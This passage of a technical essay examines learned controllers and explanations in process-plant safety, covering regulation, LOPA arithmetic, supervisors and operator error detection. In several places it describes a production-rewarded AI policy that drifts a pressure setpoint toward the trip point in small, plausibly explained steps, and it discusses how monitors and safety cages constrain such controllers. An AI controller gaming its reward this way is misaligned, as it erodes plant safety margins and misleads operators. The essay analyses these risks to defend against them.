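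The duty to explain is also limited. Article 13 requires output that users can interpret, and a plain trip signal with its pressure reading might already satisfy this. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but exempts safety components of critical infrastructure. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but doesn't set a failure rate, so a learned trip could meet every article in the table and still lack the evidence for SIL 1.

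The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to requiring a decision record. It covers machines with moving parts, so in a process plant it concerns compressors and centrifuges more than columns. Where a control system has "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for a year so that an authority can check whether the machine conforms. The manufacturer must also make it possible to log which versions of safety software have been loaded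 and to keep that log for five years.

For a compressor with a learned protection system that stops it when vibration becomes dangerous, an inspector could then see what the system decided and which version was running, though the Regulation does not require a reason for each decision. It does require that such a control system never make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and logging cannot satisfy that requirement. An outside body must also assess safety components that use machine learning in this way.

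The term "self-evolving" is ambiguous. It could cover only systems that keep learning in service, or also networks that learned their behaviour in training and have stayed fixed since. Most learned components in this field are fixed, so a manufacturer's duties depend heavily on which reading an authority adopts.

### Security agencies and safety regulators

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The voluntary guidance advises operators to understand the risks of AI before connecting it to a plant, to keep people responsible for critical decisions and to plan for the AI's failure. It also advises against using large language models to make safety decisions,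 with no exception for systems that explain their outputs fluently.

Britain's HSE has no separate rules for AI and applies existing health and safety law, which requires the company that creates a risk to assess and control it. The company can choose what evidence to use, but a decision record would help only if it showed that the controls work. Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, refers companies to IEC 61508 in its guidelines on safety functions, so an offshore operator with a trip function that uses machine learning would face the same gap between the standard's 2010 edition and the unfinished texts.

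Nuclear regulators have considered AI in protective roles in more detail. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the British, Canadian and US regulators propose to judge a system by the consequences of its failure and by how much it can do without a person. A model responsible for shutting down a reactor would need far more evidence than one that sorts maintenance reports. The regulators recognise that existing nuclear standards were not written for AI and expect developers to combine them with new methods. The same approach applies to class II components under TR 5469.

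## Separating the safety function from the learned controller

The unfinished standards matter less if a plant doesn't rely on AI for protection. A plant can use a controller that nobody can explain, as long as a separate, conventional safety function acts when the controller goes wrong. On the example column, the trip closes its own valve at 7 bar whatever the learned controller computes. The engineer who designs the trip needs to know how fast the pressure can rise and how often the trip will have to act, but doesn't need to know why the controller moved a valve.

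In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, process-automation specialist Koelemij (2026) contrasts most work on AI safety, which tries to make the AI trustworthy, with process safety, which assumes that operators, controllers, software and sensors can all be wrong. Koelemij would therefore let AI optimise and advise, but not change trip settings or bypass safeguards.

This approach requires the trip to be independent of the controller, so that whatever makes the controller fail doesn't also disable the trip. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) requires a plant to keep an ordinary basic process control system (BPCS) separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety instrumented system (SIS). The accompanying guidance (IEC, 2003) lists four places where plants usually separate the two: sensors, valves, logic and wiring.

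### Multiplying the layers

If the layers are independent, the column bursts only when all of them fail on the same occasion, so engineers multiply:

accidents per year = demands per year × PFD of the trip × PFD of the relief valve

Suppose the controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, and the trip and the relief valve each have a PFD of 0.01.

| Arrangement | Demands per year | PFD of the trip | PFD of the relief valve | Accident frequency |
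|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Learned controller, same trip | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Learned controller, better trip | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 per year |

If the learned controller causes one demand a year, accidents become ten times as frequent unless the trip's PFD is reduced to 0.001. The shut-off valve described earlier, which sticks once in a million hours, would reach 0.001 only if technicians tested it every 2,000 hours, or about every twelve weeks. The valve alone would then use the whole 0.001, with no allowance for failures of the sensor or the logic. Lundteigen chooses the stricter SIL when a target falls on the border between two, so the trip would move from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

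The table covers only one cause. In layers of protection analysis (LOPA), the usual method in the process industries, analysts repeat the multiplication for each cause and add the results. If the column also loses its cooling water once every five years, that adds 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 2 in 100,000. With the same trip, the total is then 3 in 100,000 for the conventional controller and 12 in 100,000 for the learned one. The limit in Lundteigen's worked example is 1 in 10,000 (10 in 100,000), which only the conventional controller would meet.

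The formula overestimates failed trips when demands are frequent. With yearly tests, a PFD of 0.01 means that the trip breaks about 0.02 times a year. At ten demands a year, the formula predicts 0.1 failed trips a year. This is five times as many as can occur, because the next demand reveals each fault, so each fault causes at most one failed trip. More frequent testing hardly helps at that rate, since the next demand comes on average only five weeks after the trip breaks. Engineers therefore switch to the hourly failure scale at one demand a year, and a learned controller that causes one demand a year already brings the trip to that boundary.

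### What an explanation does to the product

Suppose the supplier now adds a faithful explanation to every decision. The controller still sends the same commands, so it still causes one demand a year. The shut-off valve and the relief valve stick as often as before. The accident frequency stays at 1 in 10,000 per year.

A term changes only if somebody acts on the explanation. Engineers might notice that the policy relies on the outdoor temperature, as in the earlier example of training data from a single summer, and retrain it. If demands then fall to 0.1 a year, the accident frequency falls too. The retraining caused that reduction, and the evidence for the improvement is a count of demands. Decision records can help with the count because they show which model version was running when the pressure rose. An explanation might also help an operator intervene before the trip acts, but that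 benefit would need evidence of how operators respond.

### How much credit a control system can get

Clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511 forbids analysts to assume that an ordinary BPCS causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, even if the supplier believes its controller will almost never fail. This limit is equivalent to 0.088 failures a year, or about one in 11 years, and most companies round it to 0.1 a year. A lower rate would fall within the SIL 1 band for functions that operate continuously, so a plant that wants to claim one must design, test and maintain the controller as safety equipment.

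Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a long-standing member of the US committee on the standard, considers the figure pessimistic for hardware. At that rate, a plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year. He still accepts the figure because plants often change their control loops without a formal review, and because operators can switch a loop to manual at the wrong moment.

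The limit doesn't justify assuming a rate of 0.1 per year for a learned controller. Companies chose that figure for control loops in general, without studying any particular loop, and the analysis has to use the real rate for a controller that fails more often. After T years without a demand, the rate is below about 3/T with 95% confidence, so a plant would need 30 years without a demand to demonstrate 0.1 from experience. The four years of operation at ENEOS Materials would be far too short, even if no trip had to act in that time.

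TR 5469 contains no measured demand rates for learned controllers either, so plant operators have to count their own demands. They can estimate the rate sooner by also counting how often the pressure passes the 6 bar alarm. Suppose the pressure passed 6 bar four times a year under the old controller, and one case in 40 continued to 7 bar. This gives the original 0.1 demands a year. If the pressure passes 6 bar ten times a year under the learned controller, the same ratio gives 0.25 demands a year. The ratio may have changed as well, but a rise from four alarms to ten is a reason to investigate before the first trip.

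Analysts can also credit a BPCS for stopping upsets that start elsewhere. When the cooling water fails, the learned controller may cut the steam in time to prevent a demand on the safety function. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 limits the credit for such a layer to a factor of 10, so analysts could count the 0.2 cooling-water failures a year as no fewer than 0.02 demands a year. They can't credit the controller for responding to an upset it caused.

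A plant can count two protection layers in the basic process control system (BPCS) against an upset that began outside that system, but only one if the BPCS caused the upset. Marszal's calculations for Kenexis support a combined risk reduction factor of 100, but not 1,000, for two layers that share only a processor. A standby computer doesn't count as an independent layer, and if it holds the same policy, it would repeat the same mistake.

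A plant can claim a factor of at most 10, and only if it documents and tests the layer. Marszal's typical example is a fired heater, where a simple rule turns the burner down to a small flame when too little liquid flows through the tubes. A technician can test the rule by simulating a low flow. A successful test of a learned policy at one feed rate doesn't show how the policy responds at another. To claim the credit on the column, the plant would do better to write a fixed rule that overrides the policy, such as "if the cooling-water flow falls below half, cut the steam to 10%".

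### Where independence fails

Multiplication gives a misleadingly low answer if the controller and the trip can fail together. Suppose both read the same pressure sensor, which sticks at 5 bar once in 100 years. The learned controller no longer responds to the real pressure, which drifts upwards, and the trip never receives a reading of 7 bar. The sensor has caused the demand and disabled the trip, so only the relief valve's PFD remains in the calculation:

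0.01 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents per year

One very reliable shared sensor therefore adds ten times the original accident frequency. IEC 61511 allows shared devices only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. According to IEC's guidance, this is difficult in practice even at SIL 1. Shared valves have the same problem because a steam valve that sticks open can cause the rise in pressure and then fail to stop it.

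Separate sensors can still fail for the same reason. Marszal points out that deposits can plug two connections at once if both are in the same fluid. A learned controller with dozens of inputs also gives engineers a reason to reuse the trip's sensors. Sending those readings to the controller through an isolator is acceptable and can reduce demands on the trip, for example if the controller uses the middle of three readings. Selecting the middle reading before the data reach the network is safer, because a network that receives all three may learn to rely on one, like the controller that ignored its second thermometer.

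Good hardware separation doesn't help if the controller keeps the plant close to the trip point. Suppose upsets that raise the pressure by at least 2 bar happen once in ten years, and upsets of at least 1.2 bar happen once a year. If the column runs at 5 bar, only the larger upsets reach the trip point. But vapour condenses more easily at higher pressure, so the column can process more feed, and a policy rewarded for production may learn to run it at 5.8 bar. Every upset of at least 1.2 bar then causes a demand, and the demand rate rises from 0.1 to 1 a year although no equipment has failed.

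Koelemij describes a gradual version of this, in which a manipulated AI system moves setpoints in small, plausible steps. An ordinary reward could cause the same drift without manipulation. Forty increases of 0.02 bar would raise the column pressure from 5 to 5.8 bar, and every entry in the decision record could look harmless and have a faithful explanation. A fixed upper limit on the pressure target, stored outside the model, would stop the drift.

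The controller may also create a hazard that the trip was not designed to cover. If the column gets too little steam, volatile components stay in the liquid at the bottom and can boil off later in a storage tank built for heavier products. The column's pressure remains normal, so the trip does not activate. A conventional loop usually fails by moving its one valve too far or not at all, whereas the learned controller can move the steam and reflux valves together into a combination that no operator would try. Engineers can examine such combinations without understanding the policy. They can start with the four cases in which each valve is fully open or fully closed and check whether an existing safeguard covers each one.

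A model that controls several columns needs extra care because one mistake in its policy could make them overpressure at the same time, which rarely happens with separate controllers. Columns often release into a common pipe, and according to IEC's guidance, such pipes are not always large enough for every source at once. If several columns did overpressure together, the PFD of 0.01 for each relief valve would no longer describe the protection.

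### Retraining as a change to the plant

Management of change is the review a plant carries out before it modifies equipment, software or procedures. Lundteigen explains that for an SIS the review covers even a new setpoint, and may require engineers to return to the hazard analysis. Plants are often less strict about changes to the BPCS, where the learned controller belongs. IEC's guidance notes that uncontrolled changes to the BPCS can increase the demands on the SIS.

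Retraining a control policy can alter its response in every situation, including upsets it handled well before. When engineers adjust the gain of a PID loop, by contrast, they know which loop they have affected. A plant that reviews each new trip setting but lets the supplier upload a new policy every month is therefore not controlling the demand rate on its safety function.

IEC 61511 requires a plant to record the demand rate it assumed for each safety function, so the review can start with that rate. Suppose version 3.3 of the column's policy uses 5% less steam than version 3.2 but lets the pressure pass 6 bar in 12 of 1,000 simulated upsets, compared with three for version 3.2. The reviewers should ask whether the assumed rate of 0.1 demands a year still holds. If they can't tell, they can run version 3.3 in advisory mode first, keep version 3.2 ready to reload, and count alarms after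 the change.

### Supervising the learned controller

A plant can also reduce demands by adding a simpler system that monitors the controller. TR 5469, in the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, describes three such arrangements: limits on the AI's output, a switch to a conventional backup, and voting among several AI components. A plant can use one or combine them.

A limit on the output, sometimes called a safety cage, works whatever the model computes. But a tight limit leaves the model little to do, and a badly chosen one can cause harm. In the 14:32 record, the limit on valve movement slowed the reduction in steam while the pressure was rising. A better rule for this hazard would restrict how fast the steam can increase and let it decrease faster.

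Fixed limits also work badly on a plant that responds slowly. Suppose the pressure keeps rising at its current rate for one minute after the backup closes the steam valve. If the backup takes over at 6.5 bar while the pressure is rising by 0.8 bar a minute, the pressure reaches 7.3 bar and the trip acts anyway. The supervisor should instead calculate

pressure + rate of rise × 1 minute

and switch when the result reaches 6.5 bar. It then takes over at 5.7 bar in a fast upset and at 6.4 bar when the pressure is rising by only 0.1 bar a minute. TR 5469 recommends methods from control theory, such as barrier functions, for calculating such boundaries in more complex systems.

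The supervisor can also monitor the inputs for conditions that the training data didn't cover. Checking each reading against a minimum and a maximum is unlikely to be enough, because every reading may be normal while the combination is new. The model's confidence is an unreliable guide, since networks can assign high confidence to wrong outputs. Sensitive monitors can also raise false alarms. With one check a minute, one false alarm in every 10,000 checks would switch the column to its backup about once a week.

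Voting protects against errors that differ between models. If three networks each mishandle 1% of upsets independently, at least two will mishandle the same upset in about 0.03% of cases. But if engineers trained all three on a simulator that didn't include flow-meter faults, all three may fail together when a flow meter does. TR 5469 therefore recommends different teams, training data and labelling rules.

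A supervisor in the BPCS falls under the same limit as any other BPCS layer. If the learned controller makes one dangerous error a year and the supervisor stops nine out of ten, demands on the trip fall to 0.1 a year, and the accident frequency returns to 1 in 100,000 without a better trip. Because the controller caused the upset, the supervisor would be the only BPCS layer that counts. Marszal's rule of thumb would also require the supervisor to have its own sensor, input and output cards, and valve. A supplier who claims a factor of 100 for the supervisor has to build it to IEC 61511, which makes it a safety function itself.

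Flehmig and Lundteigen extended the TR 5469 arrangement, originally for AI inside a safety function. Their version, as presented in slides by Myklebust and colleagues, separates monitoring from supervision. A monitoring component looks for unusual inputs, gradual changes and declining performance, and reports to a supervisor, preferably a person. An updating component retrains the model offline, and the supervisor controls the model's replacement after new verification. This makes retraining part of the architecture, so management of change can cover it. The slides present a concept without measured results. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes another extension of TR 5469, which makes monitoring mandatory and adds a guard on the inputs.

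A human supervisor is suited to problems that develop over weeks, such as sensor drift or seasonal changes in the feed, but a cooling-water failure raises the column's pressure from 5 bar to the trip point in two and a half minutes.

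## Whether explanations help operators catch wrong decisions

Many suppliers of AI for process plants rely on an operator to read the explanation and step in when the model is wrong. On the example column, the operator would have to notice at 14:32 that the controller's steam cut is too small, understand why it chose that cut, judge that a deeper one is needed, switch the controller to manual and close the valve. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), the final report of a British group set up after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, divides the response to an alarm into much the same steps: observe, diagnose, plan and act. The operator has to finish all of them while the process can still be recovered.

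Explanations do little to help operators notice wrong decisions. The controller makes 1,440 decisions a day, and reading the explanation for each one for ten seconds would take an operator four hours. In practice, operators would open an explanation only after something else, such as an alarm, had drawn their attention to the column. If the cooling water has failed completely and the steam is still at its normal rate, the pressure rises from the alarm at 6 bar to the trip at 7 bar in 75 seconds. An operator who needed 10 seconds to identify the alarm, 30 to read the explanation and 20 to find and close the valve on screen would have 15 seconds left to decide whether the controller was wrong.

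### When a plant can count on the operator

In layers of protection analysis, a plant can count an operator's response to an alarm as a protection layer, usually with a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. The Buncefield group does not allow a lower figure for an ordinary alarm, and it rules out SIL 2 for any function that includes an operator's response, even if the function is built to IEC 61511.

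In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, a conference talk from the automation supplier Emerson, Logerot asked whether plants do enough to make sure that the response works nine times out of ten. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) accept a failure probability of 0.1 without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, follows explicit instructions, acts alone and can see whether the response is working. To give the operator 15 minutes between 6 and 7 bar, the pressure in the column may rise by at most 0.067 bar a minute, a twelfth of the rate after a complete loss of cooling water. The plant could therefore count on the operator if the condenser slowly gets dirty, but not if the cooling-water pump stops.

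If a response doesn't meet all four conditions, the plant can estimate its PFD. Bridges and colleagues start from an error rate of 0.0008, the lowest they consider possible, and adjust it for practice and for working conditions. For a response that each operator practises n times a year, the practice factor is

(250/n)^0.6 + 0.4 · (n/1000)²

With one practice a year, the multiplier is about 27.5, which gives a PFD of 0.0008 × 27.5 = 0.022. The level of fatigue they consider normal in the industry doubles the PFD to 0.044. If the time is barely adequate, another factor of 10 raises it to 0.44, which is above 0.1, so the plant can claim no credit.

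The same method can be used to estimate how much an explanation could matter. Bridges and colleagues use a factor of 0.2 where the diagnosis is obvious and 20 where a display is missing or misleading. With these factors, a clear and correct explanation might lower the PFD from 0.044 to about 0.009, while a misleading one would raise it to 0.88. They didn't derive the factors from AI explanations, and the analysis would use a PFD of 0.1 even with a clear and correct explanation.

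Tests at working plants support the failure probability of 0.1 for alarms with a rehearsed response. Supervisors at three chemical companies handed operators a card describing a critical alarm and timed their response. No operator failed in 98 tests covering twelve alarms, and average times of 2.2 to 7 minutes were well within the limits of 10 to 30 minutes. If the tests are representative, the failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. However, the operators did not have to notice the alarm themselves, and each alarm had a known correct response. Bridges and colleagues allow no credit for diagnosing a novel fault, which is often what an operator would have to do after a learned controller makes a mistake.

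### Conditions for an explained recommendation

Suppose a model displays "Cut the steam to 10%: cooling-water flow is falling". The operator's response to this message can't count as a protection layer against an upset that the same model caused, because the explanation would then be part of the failure.

The operator also needs information that the model didn't use. The Buncefield group, in its guidance on cross-checks, gives no credit to a checker who relies on the same wrong information as the person being checked. This applies to the blocked pressure line described earlier, where the sensor read 5.6 bar and the true pressure was 6.6 bar. The explanation "pressure is 5.6 bar, so a moderate cut is enough" would be faithful and convincing, and the operator would probably agree with it. Displaying the reading from the trip's separate sensor beside the explanation would give the operator a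 chance to see the error.

Operators also need a response they can practise. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. If a language model composes a new recommendation each time, operators have no fixed response to rehearse. A plant could avoid this by limiting the model to a few written procedures, as Alhazmi's system partly does.

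Even a good recommendation may not count as a separate layer of protection. Operators who fill fuel tanks can set their own alarms to remind them that a transfer is nearly finished, and the Buncefield group treats these alarms as part of the operator's ordinary reliability. The group also warns analysts to check whether operators have come to rely on them to know when to act. Such reliance is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of looking for other evidence.

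### Experiments in a simulated formaldehyde plant

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 48 volunteers, mostly students, each handled three faults with on-screen procedures available. For 25 of them, an AI system also named the fault, described its likely consequences and gave a shortened procedure.

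The system was unusually easy to inspect. Its main part was an influence diagram, a graph that connects possible faults and actions with their probable results and costs. A reinforcement-learning agent then chose an exact setting, but the software used it only if it lay within the range from the diagram. In one case, the agent chose a nitrogen flow of 5.6 cubic metres an hour, and the diagram's range was 4 to 7.

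| Fault | Average time to first action without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control fails | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Temperature control fails, with many alarms | 190 seconds | 117 seconds (not a significant difference) |

The AI group acted sooner but followed the situation less well. Its members scored lower when asked during the scenarios about the current state of the plant and what would happen next. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally, so the AI users apparently didn't realise they had missed anything. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest over-reliance as a cause. The overall workload score hardly differed between the groups, and only frustration was clearly lower with the AI, although they conclude that the AI reduced workload.

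*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI with simpler aids, using 92 participants in four groups. Compared with on-screen procedures, the AI again sped up recovery in the two easier scenarios and led to less serious outcomes in one of them. But the proportion of participants who failed to control the fault did not change significantly in any scenario. In the hardest scenario, which had a flood of alarms, ranking the alarms by priority, which required no AI, did reduce failures.

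Both papers compare 21 people with AI and 21 without on the same three faults. They probably describe the same participants, so the second paper is weak confirmation of the first.

Neither experiment tested whether explanations help people catch wrong decisions. The researchers didn't deliberately include wrong advice, and no group received the recommendations without the reasons. The explanations may also have contributed little to the time saved. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), an earlier paper on the same simulator, describes a panel that could show the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, which would have given the AI users a head start.

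*Shadow operator* (2023) measured how quickly operators took over when an algorithm made wrong decisions in a simulated air-separation plant, but it tested only two operators. The shortest delay was 114 seconds, partly because the effects of the wrong decisions took time to appear. The operator who had trained with the researchers' tool took over sooner than the other. At 0.8 bar a minute, the pressure in the column would rise 1.5 bar in 114 seconds, enough to take it from the alarm past the trip point.

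### Trust, understanding and error detection

Researchers measure trust by asking people how much they rely on a system or counting how often they follow it. They measure understanding by asking people what the system is doing or will do next. For a plant that relies on the operator as a safeguard, the important measure is error detection, the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. Good results on trust or understanding don't guarantee good error detection.

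Suppose an operator receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 900 of 990 | 970 of 990 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct judgements overall | 90.4% | 97.1% |

In this invented case, explanations increase both acceptance and overall accuracy, but the operator catches one error instead of four. Because wrong recommendations are rare, reporting only accuracy would hide this loss. If the learned controller makes one dangerous error a year, there are still 0.6 demands a year on the trip when the operator catches four errors in ten, and 0.9 when the operator catches one in ten. A PFD of 0.1 for the operator would have implied only 0.1 demands a year.

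Experiments outside process control show that explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice more often. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

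Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a model that predicted apartment prices to test separately whether people understood the model and whether they caught its errors. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes. Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021) cite this result in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* as a warning to designers of explanations for industrial plants, and mention information overload as the apparent cause.

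Explanations can also reduce over-reliance if they are easy to check. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, an AI helped people solve mazes. People accepted fewer of its wrong answers when the maze was hard but the explanation made the answer easy to verify. In a plant, an operator can check "cooling-water flow has fallen to 40%" against a flow meter in a few seconds, but no instrument can confirm an importance score such as "pressure 70%".

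Recent work has done little to settle whether explanations help control-room operators catch wrong decisions. Few of the studies that Dorsch and Moll reviewed measured people's decisions, and Mayne and colleagues used language models rather than people as the readers in their tests.

### What operators need, and where explanations help

Kotriwala and colleagues, most of whom work at ABB, argue that operators mainly need explanations of individual predictions, matched to their experience and the time they have. Process engineers have more theoretical training and often work on less urgent problems. An explanation for an operator has to be quick to generate and understand, but the researchers knew of only one publication that had measured how long understanding takes. They present their conclusions as theses that still need testing.

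*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) finds that SHAP and LIME results make sense to data scientists but rarely tell factory-floor operators what to do. In one example, a system estimates workers' fatigue from wearable sensors. SHAP identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors, and a dashboard displayed a continuous fatigue score, but the dashboard did not show supervisors or workers what to change. On the column, "pressure 70%" likewise gives the operator no action to take, whereas "cooling-water flow is falling; check pump P-2" does.

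The usual argument for explanations is that people won't use a system they don't trust. Kotriwala and colleagues note that operators sometimes switch off model predictive control after losing confidence in it, and expect the same to happen with unexplained machine learning. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) makes the same argument about facility managers. This is a good reason to explain an energy-saving controller, which saves nothing when switched off. The argument is weaker for safety, because an operator is right to switch off a faulty controller.

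Explanations are more promising when people have hours or days to check them. A process engineer reviewing a week of decisions can compare each reason with plant data, rerun the model and ask a colleague. In training, an instructor could pause a simulated upset, ask new operators what the controller will do next and then show them its explanation. This would give them practice in recognising normal and unusual behaviour. The result from *Shadow operator* is encouraging here, although it came from one trained operator and one comparison.

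A summary at shift handover can reveal the slow drift in the pressure target described earlier. After fifteen small increases in one shift, the incoming operator would see "pressure target up 0.3 bar since 06:00, to increase production" and could decide whether to allow the increase. The plant would still need the fixed limit on the target, because the operator may miss the summary or agree with the increase.

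Mietkiewicz and colleagues similarly recommend AI advice mainly when operators don't have time for the full procedure. Otherwise, they encourage operators to work through the procedure so that they understand the situation better. In a fast upset, however, following this recommendation makes operators more dependent on the AI when they have the least time to check it.

### From students to experienced crews

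The participants in the larger formaldehyde experiment were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that students lack the practical experience of control-room operators. The number of seconds saved would therefore probably be different for operators. An experienced operator may need less help with a familiar fault and may recognise bad advice that a student would follow.

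Experience could also make over-reliance worse. The participants used the AI in three short scenarios and knew that something would go wrong. A plant operator may see correct recommendations for months before the first dangerous one, and attention can lapse during the many quiet hours. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviews the formaldehyde research, among other work, and proposes experimental designs for studying this kind of repeated use. Until someone runs such an experiment with plant crews, it will remain unknown which effect of experience is stronger.

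The limits set by the process itself do apply to experienced crews. They have the same 75 seconds between the alarm and the trip, and they can't detect a blocked sensor from an explanation based on that sensor. The three chemical companies ran their alarm drills with real operators, so the drills are better evidence about experienced staff than the student experiments are, but only for known alarms with rehearsed responses.

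A plant could test its own crews by adding wrong recommendations to simulator exercises. The crews would have to catch all of about 30 wrong recommendations to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. If one exercise in ten contained an error, the test would take 300 exercises, or 75 hours at 15 minutes each, which five shift crews could share. To find out what the explanations contribute, the plant would have to run a comparable set of exercises without them. The explanations for the wrong recommendations should be plausible, because an operator who catches only obvious errors would still miss the blocked pressure line.

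## Does decision traceability support a safety claim? The argument step by step

Exercises with planted errors would give a plant evidence about its operators, but a supplier who offers traceable decisions as evidence of safety is making a claim about the AI itself, and an assessor would expect a safety case for it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers start with a broad claim, such as "the column's high-pressure protection is safe enough", and divide it into narrower claims until evidence can settle each one directly. For example, they can check "the steam valve closes within three seconds" with a stopwatch.

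Suppliers rarely write out the argument that leads from traceable decisions to safety. For a learned component such as the trip network, it would need five premises:

1. The system records every decision with an explanation.
2. Each explanation is faithful to what the model computed.
3. A faithful explanation shows whether the decision met a safety requirement.
4. What holds for the recorded decisions also holds for demands that have not happened yet.
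5. All this is enough for the SIL required.

A supplier with enough storage can record every decision. Gaps are most likely during an upset, when a flood of alarms loads the same network, so a buyer should inspect records from a simulated upset rather than from normal operation. It is harder to ensure that explanations are faithful, meaning that they describe the calculation that produced the decision. Attributions and written rationales often aren't faithful, but a short decision tree automatically is, because the path through the tree is the calculation. The next step of the argument assumes that a supplier has both complete records and faithful explanations.

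### From an explanation to a requirement

Suppose the column has the requirement "while the cooling-water flow is below half of normal, the steam valve must be no more than 10% open". At 14:32 the learned controller set the valve to 35%, and the explanation was "pressure 70%, tray temperature 20%, valve positions 10%". If the flow was at 40% of normal, the decision broke the requirement. If it was at 80%, the requirement didn't apply. The record and the explanation are the same in both cases, because the flow isn't one of the controller's inputs. An engineer can check whether the decision met the requirement by looking up the flow in the plant's archive and comparing the 35% opening with the 10% limit, without reading the explanation.

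A supplier could reply that some requirements concern the reasons for a decision, such as "the trip must act at 7 bar whatever the flow meter reads". If a faithful explanation shows that a high flow reading delayed the trip, the network has violated this requirement. But one explanation can only reveal a violation. To show that the network always meets the requirement, engineers need a proof or tests over the whole range of readings.

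*Explainable AI* (2026), a paper on machine learning in science and engineering, is more optimistic and proposes explanations as a route to certification. Engineers would check whether a model's reasoning agrees with conservation laws and other known physics, which the paper compares to inspecting a structure. On the column, a model that cuts the steam when there is less cooling water agrees with the heat balance. The comparison to inspection works best for explanations of a whole model, because an inspector examines all of a bridge, while an explanation of one decision covers only one set of readings.

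In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) object that many explanations are the wrong kind of evidence for a safety case. They derived 19 criteria from four publications on the safety of automated driving and machine learning, then asked whether each of six types of explanation could meet each criterion even in principle. One criterion requires a chain of cause and effect from a triggering condition to the dangerous behaviour. SHAP cannot meet it, however much the software improves, because its output is a ranked list of inputs. SHAP failed nine of the 19 criteria, while causal graphs, like the one that traced the drain valve's movement back to the feed, failed none.

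An explanation can have the right form and still be wrong. The researchers disturbed 1,996 driving clips in seven ways, such as adding fog or changing the brightness. In one clip, a change in brightness shifted the planned path by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness only eighth among the possible causes, and the causal model identified a symptom instead of the brightness change. At the strictest statistical setting, the causal model found effects for only three of the seven disturbances, while a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found effects for all seven. The researchers also assigned the methods' scores themselves, and they acknowledge that a looser reading of "cause" in the standards would favour causal methods less.

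### From recorded decisions to future demands

The single-neuron trip described earlier acts at 8 bar instead of 7 if the flow meter fails and reads 1.5 times the normal flow. Suppose one version of the trip has this flaw and another caps the flow reading at its normal value. As long as the meter reads normal or below, both versions do the same calculation, so their decisions and faithful explanations are identical, and even years of perfect records from normal operation cannot show which version is installed.

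A trip that checks the pressure once a second makes 31.5 million decisions a year, nearly all of them "don't trip". A network that could never trip would be right every time until the first demand. Explanations would help an engineer find this fault, because a faithful attribution of the network's score would give pressure no share. But even with explanations, the decision records don't measure how often the trip fails on demand.

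The PFD refers only to demands, so an assessor has to count those. If a trip has a PFD of p and the demands are independent, the chance that it passes n of them without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is below p, the supplier needs enough failure-free demands that a system with a PFD of p would have at most a 5% chance of handling them all without failing. For a PFD of 0.01, 299 demands are enough, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This is in line with the figure of about 300 in IEC 61508's overview of techniques.

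| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free demands needed | Time at one demand in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| PFD below 0.1 (SIL 1) | 29 | 290 years |
| PFD below 0.01 (SIL 2) | 299 | 2,990 years |
| PFD below 0.001 (SIL 3) | 2,995 | 29,950 years |

The column's learned controller would make 2.1 million decisions in four years. At an average of one demand every ten years, there is a 67% chance of no demand in that time. The supplier could then show an assessor two million explained decisions from a period in which no demand had tested the trip.

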